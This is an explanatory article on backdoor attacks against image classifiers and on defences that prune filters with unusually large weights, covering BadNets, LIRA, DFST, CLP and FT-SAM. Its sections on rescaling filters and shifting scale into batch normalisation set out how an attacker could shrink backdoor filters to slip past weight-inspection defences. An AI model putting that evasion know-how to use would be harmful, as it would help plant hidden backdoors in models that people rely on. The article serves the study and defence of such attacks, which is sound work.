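# Backdoor attacks with low-magnitude filters, and why magnitude-based defences miss them

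## Backdoors in image classifiers and what a defender can see

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as one without, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is in the picture. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must encode this behaviour, so several defences search them for filters with unusually large weights. A filter is a block of weights that responds to one kind of pattern.

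In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) reported that penalising large filters did not fully remove the backdoors left by LIRA and DFST, two attacks from 2021. They suggested that the backdoor filters in these models "may have smaller magnitudes", which would make them hard to tell from redundant filters, which a network can lose without noticeable change. This explanation is tentative, and the paper's main plots of filter size cover six other attacks but not these two. Judging it requires some knowledge of how a backdoor gets into a network and what someone who receives the finished network can measure.

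### A fixed patch on CIFAR-10

The standard example of a backdoor attack comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, and researchers now call the attack BadNets. They often run it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

The attacker picks 5,000 training images at random and stamps the same patch on each. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses a 3×3 checkerboard in the lower right corner, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker then relabels every stamped image as one target class, such as aeroplane. The poisoning rate is the share of training images altered this way, here 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%.

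Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training images. The model learns from the 45,000 untouched images to tell the ten classes apart. The stamped images show cats, ships and trucks, all labelled "aeroplane". The patch is the one thing they have in common, so the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to learn that the patch means aeroplane.

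Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it classifies as the attacker wants. Li, Jiang and Yi ran the attack on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and got a clean accuracy of 92.43% and an ASR of 100%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, trained a close variant of the network without any attack and reached 93.65%. The training set-ups differ, so the gap of about one point does not measure the harm done by the backdoor. Triggered images that already belong to the attacker's target class can't show whether the trigger worked, because the target label is also their correct label. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, therefore exclude that class when computing the ASR, which leaves 9,000 test images on CIFAR-10.

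An attacker can succeed with far fewer poisoned images. Li, Jiang and Yi still measured an ASR of 98.93% with 500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 1%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, clean accuracy fell to 89.97%, which a careful user might notice.

At moderate poisoning rates, a defender has little to notice. Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Testing on clean images, no matter how many, cannot expose the backdoor because they never trigger it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored traffic-sign model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

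### Filters, and what training does to them

The digit network in *BadNets* is small enough to show how a convolutional layer works. Its first layer has 16 filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights. The layer places each grid at every position on the 28×28 image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, so the sum is high wherever the image resembles the pattern in the grid. The sums from one filter form a 24×24 map, which is that filter's output channel. The second layer has 32 filters. Each takes all 16 channels as input, so it has 16×5×5 = 400 weights, and it also produces a single channel.

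Papers on backdoors often use "neuron" to mean a whole filter together with its channel. Wu and Wang count 4,810 such neurons in ResNet-18, compared with 11 million weights, which is one reason defenders search filter by filter.

Most modern convolutional networks put a step called batch normalisation after each convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster. During training it takes a channel's values over a small batch of images, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the output is

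y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Once training ends, μ and σ stay fixed, so batch normalization multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. How strongly a channel responds therefore depends on γ and σ as well as on the weights in its filter.

Weight decay is a training rule that pulls every weight towards zero. In the form given by D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, each step replaces a weight w with

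(1 − ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the loss),

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay, and the gradient says how the loss changes with that weight. Li, Jiang and Yi start with η = 0.1 and use λ = 0.0005, so in this plain form a step takes 0.005% off every weight. That is tiny, but one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, and they train for 200 passes. A weight that the loss does not push back up will dwindle. This is the usual ground for treating a small filter as an unimportant one. D'Angelo and colleagues dispute the textbook account of why weight decay helps, namely that it keeps a model simple, and argue that it helps by changing the course of training. The pull towards zero is there on either account.

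Pruning a filter means setting all its weights to zero. This removes its channel and the weights in the next layer that take that channel as input. The technique comes from work on reducing the computation networks need. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) removed the filters with the smallest weights first. This cut the computation of the VGG-16 network by 34%, and retraining restored close to its original accuracy.

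Defenders prune to remove the backdoor while leaving the rest of the model alone, and this can work very well if they choose the right filters. Using 500 clean images, Wu and Wang reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets model from 99.97% to 0.45%, though clean accuracy also fell from 93.73% to 90.20%. Li, Jiang and Yi prune just 30 neurons per model.

Choosing the filters is the hard part, because a backdoor does not always have dedicated filters. When Gu and colleagues visualised the first-layer filters in their digit networks, they found some that specialised in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, although three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. They suspected that these networks build up detection of the trigger over several layers, because signs and the triggers on them appear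 at many sizes and angles.

### Attackers who poison data and attackers who supply the model

In the CIFAR-10 example, the attacker changed only the images and their labels. Wu and colleagues call this data poisoning and distinguish it from attacks in which the attacker also controls the training. In data poisoning, the victim chooses the network, the weight decay and the number of training steps, so the attacker can influence the size of the backdoor filters only indirectly, through the choice of trigger and images.

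An attacker who trains the model and hands it over has much more freedom. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, call this a supply-chain attack. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, the user fixes the architecture and checks accuracy on a private set of images, and the attacker may do anything that passes those checks, including setting weights by hand. Screening the training data helps little here because, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, an attack on the weights may leave no clear trace in the data.

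Gu and colleagues used some of this freedom to strengthen a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs, which a user would later retrain on Swedish signs. They multiplied the incoming weights of the classifier's trigger-detecting neurons by 20. This lowered accuracy after retraining from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered images, and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean images. The threat model also allows an attacker to make backdoor weights smaller, for instance by adding a penalty on large ones to the loss.

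LIRA is a supply-chain attack that, according to Wu and colleagues, learns the trigger and the model's weights together. Xu, Koffas and colleagues place DFST in the same group. Instead of a fixed patch, both attacks use dynamic or latent triggers, which depend on the image or work through the model's internal features. Their designers could have shaped the weights, but that doesn't mean they did. Xu, Koffas and colleagues judge that supply-chain attacks have concentrated on effectiveness without fully considering defences that inspect the weights. If LIRA and DFST do produce small backdoor filters, that is more likely a by-product than a design goal.

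### What the weights and a few clean images allow

The defender in this literature is usually someone who has downloaded a trained model and does not trust it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods start from an already trained model. Such a defender has the weights and a small set of clean images, but does not know the training data or the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which methods change the trained model, often using a limited amount of trusted clean data.

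A "small" clean dataset usually means 1% or 5% of the training set, which is 500 or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. At least one pruning method, CLP, uses only the weights and no images. Abad and colleagues object that access to clean training data is unrealistic for models from public repositories, and would prefer defences to use similar images from outside the training set. Li, Jiang and Yi allow for images collected from the internet, but their experiments use 1% of the training data, which probably makes their method and the ones they compare it with look better than they would with internet images.

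Papers label this kind of access differently. Abad and colleagues would call a defender who has the weights but no training data "gray-box", whereas *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) reserves that term for partial access and calls full access to the weights "white-box". A black-box defender can only submit images and read the model's outputs, so they cannot measure its filters.

For a defender who does hold the weights and some clean images, the measurements that matter divide as follows.

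| Measurement | What it requires | Available to the defender? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm: the size of a filter's weights | Weights | Yes |
| Channel Lipschitz bound: a ceiling on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input | Weights | Yes |
| Clean accuracy, and each channel's activity on ordinary images | Weights, clean images | Yes |
| Clean loss change: the rise in loss on clean images after pruning one filter | Weights, clean images | Yes |
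| Attack success rate | Trigger | No |
| Backdoor loss change: the rise in loss on the backdoor task after pruning one filter | Weights, trigger | No |
| Trigger-activated change: the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears | Weights, trigger | No |

The measurements available to a defender can be coarse. With 500 clean images, one extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so the defender will struggle to see the effect of removing a filter that matters only slightly.

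Measuring directly which filters carry the backdoor requires the trigger. Researchers have it because they planted the backdoor themselves, and much of what the field knows about backdoor filters comes from such tests. Xu, Koffas and colleagues use trigger-activated change to analyse attacks and say that it cannot serve as a practical defence. Without the trigger, a defender also cannot confirm that a repair has worked, since that would mean measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

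A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used method, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class, then trains the model to ignore it. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Jiang and Yi, it cut the ASR of the fixed patch from 100% to 5.54%. But the ASR was still 97.30% for LIRA and 99.02% for DFST, so a defender facing either attack would still have only the weights and the clean images to work with.

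## What the weight norm of a filter measures

A filter's weight norm, which measures the size of its weights, is the easiest thing to measure in a suspect model because it requires no images and no trigger. But the norm is only loosely related to what the filter does. Two networks can give the same output on every possible image and still have very different filter norms.

### The norm of a four-weight filter

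The l1 norm of a filter is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both follow from one formula, which *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) gives for a whole filter:

‖w‖ₚ = (Σ |wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over every input channel and every position in the filter's grid.

A filter with one input channel and a 2×2 grid of weights 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 1.2 has an l1 norm of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.9 and an l2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0 + 1.44) = √1.69 = 1.3. A filter with four weights of 0.475 has the same l1 norm but an l2 norm of only 0.95, because squaring makes a few large weights count for more than many moderate ones.

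The choice between the l1 and l2 norms rarely matters much. Li, Kadav and colleagues found l1 slightly better for choosing filters in one layer of VGG-16 and saw no significant difference elsewhere. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) cites a later method, Soft Filter Pruning, for which l2 worked slightly better. Li, Jiang and Yi use the l2 norm in their plots of backdoored models, and from here on "norm" means l2 unless otherwise stated.

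### Why a small filter should matter little

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum that a filter computes at any position to at most the norm of the filter times the norm of the input patch. A filter with small weights can therefore produce only small sums from a given input. Li, Kadav and colleagues reason that such a filter tends to give weaker activations than others in its layer. If weak activations add little to the next layer, removing the filter should barely change the network's output.

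They tested this on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 by removing the smallest filters, the largest filters or random ones from one layer at a time. In every layer, removing the smallest 90% of filters left accuracy higher than removing a random 90%. Removing the largest filters made accuracy fall quickly. Each layer with 512 filters could lose at least the smallest 60% with no effect on accuracy, even before retraining.

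In their argument, Li, Jiang and Yi explicitly assume that training used weight decay or a similar penalty, so that a filter's norm rises with its total contribution to clean accuracy and to the backdoor. They report that the link between norm and importance is less obvious in models with weak regularisation or unfinished training. Someone who downloads a model usually has to rely on the supplier's account of how it was trained.

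Doubts about the premise that filters with smaller norms are less informative predate its use against backdoors. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a compression method that does not critically depend on it. The method trains the network so that the outputs of some channels become constant, then removes those channels and adjusts the biases of the layers that used them.

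### A filter ten times smaller with the same effect

Many convolutional networks pass each channel through a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c as well:

ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x).

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) shows that multiplying all the weights entering a unit by c and dividing all the weights leaving it by c therefore does not change the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such equivalences, cites a different 2015 paper, by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, for the same rule.

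The four-weight filter illustrates the rule with c = 0.1. In this example, the filter has a bias (a constant added to the sum) of 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the filter's output by 2. The input patch holds the values 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | 0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2 | 0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Norm of the filter | 1.3 | 0.13 |
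| Sum on the patch, with bias | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| After the ReLU | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Matching weight in the next layer | 2 | 20 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A patch of 0, 1, 0 and 0 gives −0.3 in the original and −0.03 in the rescaled version, and the ReLU turns both into zero. Although the filter's norm has changed, the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same clean accuracy and, if there is a backdoor, the same attack success rate.

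Larger weights in the next layer compensate for the filter's small norm, but they may be hard to notice. Suppose each filter in that layer takes 512 input channels and has equally large weights for all of them. Multiplying the weights for one channel by ten raises every filter's norm by only about 9%, so a defender who ranked those filters by norm would see nothing odd. Grouping the weights by input channel instead would show one group with a norm ten times as large as the others.

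Weight decay does distinguish the two versions. The squares of the weights and bias in the example add up to 5.70 in the original and about 400 in the rescaled copy, so further training with weight decay would push the copy back towards the original scale. For a given function, the sum of squares is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. A ReLU network without batch normalisation should come close to this balance if it has trained long enough under weight decay. In a balanced network, a small filter also has small outgoing weights, so the compression argument holds. An attacker who rescales the filter after training breaks the balance without losing any accuracy.

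Rescaling also affects later training. Neyshabur and colleagues took ordinary starting weights for networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, picked 2,000 units at random and rescaled each by a random factor. Standard gradient descent did much worse from the rescaled weights, and in many cases its errors were too large to fit on their plots. A defence that fine-tunes a suspect model could therefore give different results on two copies that are scaled differently but classify every image alike.

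Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output, because the factors 0.1 and 10 cancel. A filter's norm covers only one step of each path, so the factors don't cancel there. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses these products to choose a good rescaling of a network, and estimates that ResNet-18 has around 10⁵³ paths. That is too many to list, but for ordinary feed-forward networks Neyshabur and colleagues can add up the paths' contributions in a single pass.

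### Batch normalisation and the scale of a convolution

Shrinking a filter is even easier in a network with batch normalisation. Multiplying the filter's weights by 0.1 reduces its raw output x, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ tenfold. The normalised value (x − μ)/σ stays the same, so the next layer needs no adjustment. Zhao and colleagues list this as a separate symmetry that holds for any positive factor on any channel, and note that other normalisation layers often have a similar one. Ioffe and Szegedy had already listed making gradients less dependent on the scale of the weights as a benefit of batch normalisation.

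The cancellation is slightly imperfect because batch normalisation divides by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant omitted from the earlier formula. With a common value of 0.00001 for ε, the output shrinks by about 0.01% if σ falls from 2 to 0.2, which is negligible. The constant starts to matter when the filter is so small that σ² approaches ε. When the two are equal, the normalised value is 29% smaller than it would be without ε.

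During training, batch normalisation's mean μ and standard deviation σ adjust automatically to a filter's scale. In a finished model they are fixed, so someone who shrinks a filter tenfold by hand must also multiply the stored mean by 0.1 and the stored variance by 0.01. These edits all stay within one layer, which makes them easier than ReLU rescaling in a network such as ResNet-18. Each ResNet-18 block adds the output of its second convolution to a shortcut from earlier layers, so rescaling one of that convolution's channels after batch normalisation would require rescaling the shortcut too.

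Batch normalisation also changes why a filter ends up small. Apart from the effect of ε, the training loss does not depend on the length of the filter's weight vector. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to that vector, and a plain gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. The length tends towards the value at which these two effects balance. That value depends on how large the filter's gradients have been, not on how strong an output the network needs from the filter.

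In practice the norm can still be a decent guide to a filter's importance, because a filter that later layers barely use receives small gradients and shrinks. Li, Kadav and colleagues pruned the smallest filters from a VGG-16 with good results, even though it had batch normalisation after every convolution. This shows that norm and importance were correlated in networks they had trained normally, but the correlation may not hold in a model whose supplier was free to choose the scale.

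### Measuring a filter by its effect

Researchers who want to know what a filter contributes can remove it and see what happens. Li, Jiang and Yi define two measures of this kind. Write F for the network, F₋ₖ for the network without filter k, L for the loss, δ(x) for image x with the trigger added, and t for the label the attacker wants. Then

clean loss change (CLC) = average of L(F₋ₖ(x), y) − L(F(x), y),

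backdoor loss change (BLC) = average of L(F₋ₖ(δ(x)), t) − L(F(δ(x)), t),

where y is the correct label of x and the averages run over a set of test images. Suppose that removing a filter raises the clean loss from 0.30 to 0.31 and the backdoor loss from 0.02 to 1.50. Its CLC is 0.01 and its BLC is 1.48, so it matters to the backdoor and hardly at all to ordinary images. Either number can also be negative, if the network does better without the filter.

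Neither rescaling changes these measures, because removing a filter leaves the same network whatever size the filter had. Computing the exact CLC for all 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18 requires running the clean images through 4,810 pruned networks. To avoid this, Li, Jiang and Yi approximate the CLC by multiplying each weight in the filter by its gradient, adding up the products and reversing the sign. ReLU rescaling doesn't change this approximation either, since weights ten times smaller have gradients ten times larger. The approximation assumes that the loss changes linearly as the filter's weights shrink to zero, which is a rough guess for a filter with a large effect.

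Trigger-activated change (TAC) looks at the channel's output instead of the loss. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define it as

TAC = average over x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖₂,

where Fₖ(x) is the output map of channel k. If a channel has just two output values, and the trigger changes them from 1 and 2 to 4 and 6, the change for that image is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

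Trigger-activated change (TAC) is often used to decide which filters carry a backdoor, but it also depends on scale. Dividing a ReLU channel's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten reduces a TAC of 5 to 0.5, yet the trigger works exactly as before. A channel can therefore have a modest TAC and still carry the backdoor through large weights in the next layer.

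### The channel Lipschitz bound

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Zheng and colleagues apply the idea to the whole path from the image to a single channel. They bound the constant for channel k in layer l by

‖wₖ‖ × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁,

where wₖ stands for the channel's own weights and each s is the most that an earlier layer can stretch any input, known as its spectral norm. The ReLUs add nothing, because a ReLU never makes a difference larger. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so comparing them requires only the part that comes from their own weights.

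Zheng and colleagues abbreviate "channel Lipschitz constant" to CLC and its upper bound to UCLC. Two years later, Li, Jiang and Yi used CLC for clean loss change, which is unrelated.

Computing the exact value for a convolution is slow, so Zheng and colleagues approximate it. They arrange the filter's weights in a table, with one row for each input channel and one column for each position in the grid, and take the table's spectral norm. A 3×3 filter gives nine columns, so its l2 norm is between one and three times this spectral norm. The Lipschitz measure is therefore not far from the weight norm for the raw weights of a convolution.

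A filter's weight norm is more informative when it includes the batch-normalisation scale. In a finished model, convolution and batch normalisation together are a single linear step with weights w × γ/√(σ² + ε). Suppose one filter has norm 0.13 and σ = 0.02, and another has norm 1.3 and σ = 1, both with γ = 1. The first filter's raw norm is ten times smaller, but with batch normalisation included the norms are 6.5 and 1.3, so the upper bound on its output is five times higher.

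Zheng and colleagues compute their bound on the combined convolution and batch normalisation step. Xu, Koffas and colleagues apply the measure in their own attack using the weights before batch normalisation, so a filter may stand out under one version but not the other. Including the batch normalisation scale only partly solves the problem. Multiplying γ and β by 0.1 and the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 reduces the combined bound tenfold without changing the network's function.

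| Measure | Data needed besides the weights | After ReLU rescaling by 0.1 | After shrinking a convolution tenfold before batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | None | Falls tenfold | Falls tenfold |
| Clean loss change | Labelled clean images | Same | Same |
| Backdoor loss change | Images, trigger, target label | Same | Same |
| Trigger-activated change | Images, trigger | Falls tenfold | Same, if measured after batch normalisation |
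| Lipschitz bound on raw weights | None | Falls tenfold | Falls tenfold |
| Lipschitz bound with batch normalisation | None | Falls tenfold (through γ and β) | Same |

The last column ignores ε and assumes that the stored mean and variance shrink along with the filter. Computing either of the two measures that stay the same throughout requires images.

### Comparing filters in different layers

Norms from different layers are not directly comparable, even in a model with no backdoor. A 3×3 filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights, and one with 512 input channels has 4,608. If a typical weight is 0.02 in both, their norms are about 0.48 and 1.36. Li, Kadav and colleagues found that the distribution of filter norms varied considerably from layer to layer in VGG-16. A defender who used a single cut-off for the whole network would mostly be selecting filters by their layer.

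Li, Jiang and Yi deal with this by dividing each filter's norm by the square root of the sum of the squared norms in its layer. In a layer with two filters of norms 3 and 4, the results are 0.6 and 0.8. The results still depend on the number of filters in the layer. If all the filters have equal norms, each scores 0.125 in a layer of 64 and 0.044 in a layer of 512. Li, Jiang and Yi normalise clean loss change in the same way, so pooling wide and narrow layers could produce some correlation between the two measures even if there were none within any layer.

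Zheng and colleagues avoid this by comparing each channel with the average of its own layer. They flag a channel only if its Lipschitz value is more than a set number of standard deviations above that average (three in their CIFAR-10 tests). Both methods cancel a rescaling applied equally to every filter in a layer, but they can't undo the rescaling of a single filter, which is the case that matters for hiding a backdoor.

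### Weight size is not activation size

Some papers use "magnitude" for the size of a filter's output. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin test their attack against what they call magnitude-based pruning, in which the defender runs test images through the model, records how strongly each filter activates and removes the least active filters first. One of the papers they cite for the technique, by Li, Kadav and colleagues, instead ranks filters by their weights. *Pruning Filters while Training for Efficiently Optimizing Deep Learning Networks* (2020) also calls pruning by mean activation "another form of magnitude-driven pruning".

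The word "norm" can also mislead, because it may refer to activations rather than weights. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares the l1, l2 and l∞ (largest absolute value) norms of activation maps. Removing neurons with high activations cut the attack success rate on a traffic-sign model from 81.61% to 48.42%, but that result has no bearing on whether backdoor filters have large weights.

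Weight norms and activation magnitudes can rank the same filters differently. Li, Kadav and colleagues compared the l1 norm of the weights with five activation measures, which they computed over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Pruning by weight norm gave better accuracy than pruning by four of the five. The fifth, based on how much a channel's output varies, did as well or better until about 60% of the filters had been pruned, and then fell behind.

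The difference between weight norm and activation size is larger for backdoors, because activation size depends on the images. A filter that detects the trigger can activate very little on clean photographs and strongly on triggered ones, while its weight norm stays the same. When Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that LIRA and DFST leave filters of small magnitude, they mean the weights. The channels those filters produce could still respond strongly to the trigger.

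## Defences that treat a large norm as a sign of a backdoor

Rescaling can change a filter's norm without changing what the filter does, but after ordinary training the norm may still reflect the filter's function. Three defences published between 2022 and 2024 rely on this link and look for the backdoor among filters with unusually large weights. Most of the evidence that backdoor filters tend to have large weights comes from their tests.

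### Why a backdoor should need large weights

To make a model classify a photograph of a truck as an aeroplane, a trigger patch in one corner must override the truck's features. The patch is tiny, so the network has to amplify it strongly. A filter multiplies its input by its weights, so strong amplification should require large weights. Many filters have large weights because the model uses them to classify ordinary images, and a defender with clean images can identify those. The defender therefore suspects filters that have large weights but contribute little to clean accuracy.

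*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of this argument, saying that neurons with large norms can make backdoor features override normal ones. Xu, Koffas and colleagues conjecture that when a trigger is too faint to see, the network may need more influential internal features to react to it, because the trigger changes the pixels less. By this reasoning, an imperceptible trigger like LIRA's should lead to larger backdoor filters.

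The objections to the argument aim at different steps of it:

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The trigger must override the features of the true class | A trigger built from patterns that the model already associates with the target class has less to override |
| Overriding takes strong amplification | An attacker who learns the trigger together with the model can fit it to directions in which the network is already sensitive |
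| Strong amplification shows up as large weights | Many filters can share the work, and rescaling can move the amplification into batch normalisation or the next layer |
| A large filter that adds little to clean accuracy is suspect | Some backdoor filters also serve clean images, and without weight decay a useless filter can stay large |

Amplification is easy to spread across layers because it multiplies from one layer to the next. Ten layers that each double a signal amplify it 1,024 times, and none of them needs an unusually large filter.

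### Fine-tuning that disturbs large weights

Training a suspect model further on clean images, the obvious repair, often leaves the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. After 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, the attack success rate had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The model already fitted the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed. Neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC) had no larger gradients than the rest.

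Zhu and colleagues then plotted each neuron's weight norm against its TAC for ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. They describe the two as highly correlated. Two of the attacks, Input-aware and WaNet, use dynamic triggers. Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. So a dynamic trigger does not by itself lead to small backdoor filters.

These plots are the most direct support for the large-norm argument, but they come without a correlation coefficient. Some correlation would also appear in any network because TAC grows with a filter's scale, so large filters should tend to react more to a harmless patch as well. Xu, Koffas and colleagues partly address this concern, since they found much higher TAC values in backdoored models than in clean ones. The strong response to the trigger is therefore real, but they compared activations rather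 than norms.

The defence that Zhu and colleagues built on this observation is called FT-SAM. It fine-tunes the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change a little. At each step, the method finds a small disturbance ε of the weights that raises the clean loss as much as possible. It computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Zhu and colleagues limit the disturbance by

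√(Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ,

so a large weight may move further than a small one. To a first approximation, the worst disturbance is

εᵢ = ρ × wᵢ² × gᵢ / √(Σ wⱼ²gⱼ²),

where gᵢ is the gradient of the clean loss for weight i. Take a network with only two weights, 1 and 0.1, and suppose that both have the same gradient and ρ is 0.1. The larger weight moves by about 0.1 and the smaller by about 0.001, which is 10% of the one and 1% of the other.

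FT-SAM depends less on the raw size of weights than this example suggests. The product of a weight and its gradient determines the proportional change εᵢ/wᵢ, and rescaling a filter while adjusting the next layer to match leaves that product unchanged. If an attacker hid a backdoor by rescaling alone, FT-SAM would therefore disturb its weights by the same proportion, although the update that follows would differ between the original and rescaled networks. FT-SAM could work on a backdoor with small filters, so its success is only indirect evidence that backdoor filters are large.

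With 2,500 clean images and a poisoning rate of 10%, FT-SAM cut the average success rate of the ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 38.81%. Against Input-aware, ordinary fine-tuning left a success rate of 65.85% and FT-SAM left 1.07%. Against WaNet, the two methods hardly differed, at 1.26% and 0.96%. Even with 500 clean images, FT-SAM brought every attack's success rate below 5%.

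Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, but two attacks account for the gain. Both had left the model with about 84.5% accuracy, which fine-tuning repaired. Over the other eight attacks, accuracy fell by about half a point on average. It fell further on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and more varied images. Average accuracy there went from 56.35% to 52.18%, while the attack success rate dropped from 89.64% to 1.16%.

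Zhu and colleagues also compared the weights before and after applying their defence. Norms fell overall, and neurons with larger norms changed more, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changed them little. This fits the large-norm argument, but a general fall in norms is weak evidence in a network with batch normalisation, where a filter can shrink without any change in its effect.

### Pruning by the channel Lipschitz bound

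Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), the method of Zheng and colleagues, is the simplest of the three defences. It treats each layer separately:

1. Combine each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it.
2. Compute the spectral norm of each filter's combined weights.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these values over the layer.
4. Prune every channel whose value exceeds the mean by more than u standard deviations.

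Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, 63 with a spectral norm of 1 and one with a norm of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the cut-off at u = 3 is about 1.78 and CLP prunes the large channel. If 16 channels have a norm of 3 instead, the mean rises to 1.5, the standard deviation to 0.87 and the cut-off to about 4.1, so CLP prunes nothing. In any layer, at most a tenth of the channels can have norms three standard deviations or more above the mean. CLP can therefore find a backdoor that sits in a few channels, but if the backdoor occupies a quarter of the layer, CLP can't find all of it.

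CLP is closely related to pruning by norm, because a filter's spectral norm is never far from its l2 norm, but the two norms can rank filters differently. The l2 norm combines a filter's response over all input directions, while the spectral norm measures only the strongest direction, which makes it better suited to finding a filter that detects one particular pattern. CLP also accounts for batch normalisation, unlike the raw weight norm.

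CLP omits the general argument's check on whether a large filter matters to clean images. Removing filters without this check could do a lot of damage, since an ordinary VGG-16 loses accuracy quickly when its largest filters are removed. CLP limits the damage by removing only extreme outliers.

In the original tests, CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. WaNet's success rate fell from 99.67% to 0.56%, and Input-aware's from 97.91% to 9.88%. Zheng and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the Lipschitz bound and TAC, though they plotted it only for a BadNets model.

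Choosing u is harder than one would expect from these averages. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other networks that Zheng and colleagues tried. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 in general. The range of safe values was narrowest for the clean-label attack, which alters images of the target class without changing their labels. They suggest that its backdoor channels may have less extreme Lipschitz values. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so unlike researchers, they cannot see where it drops as u decreases.

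Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, object that CLP ignores data, which can reveal the behaviour of a backdoored network. They score each filter by

spectral norm × √(saliency / (correlation × activation norm)).

Saliency is the average size of the filter's gradients on clean images. The activation norm measures how strongly the channel responds to those images, and correlation measures how closely its responses follow those of other channels in the layer. A filter is suspicious if it has large weights and high saliency, but its channel responds weakly to clean images and correlates weakly with the others in the layer. With ten clean images, the method more than halved attack success rates and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 7%. FT-SAM achieved much better results, but with far more data.

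### The weight penalty in Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning

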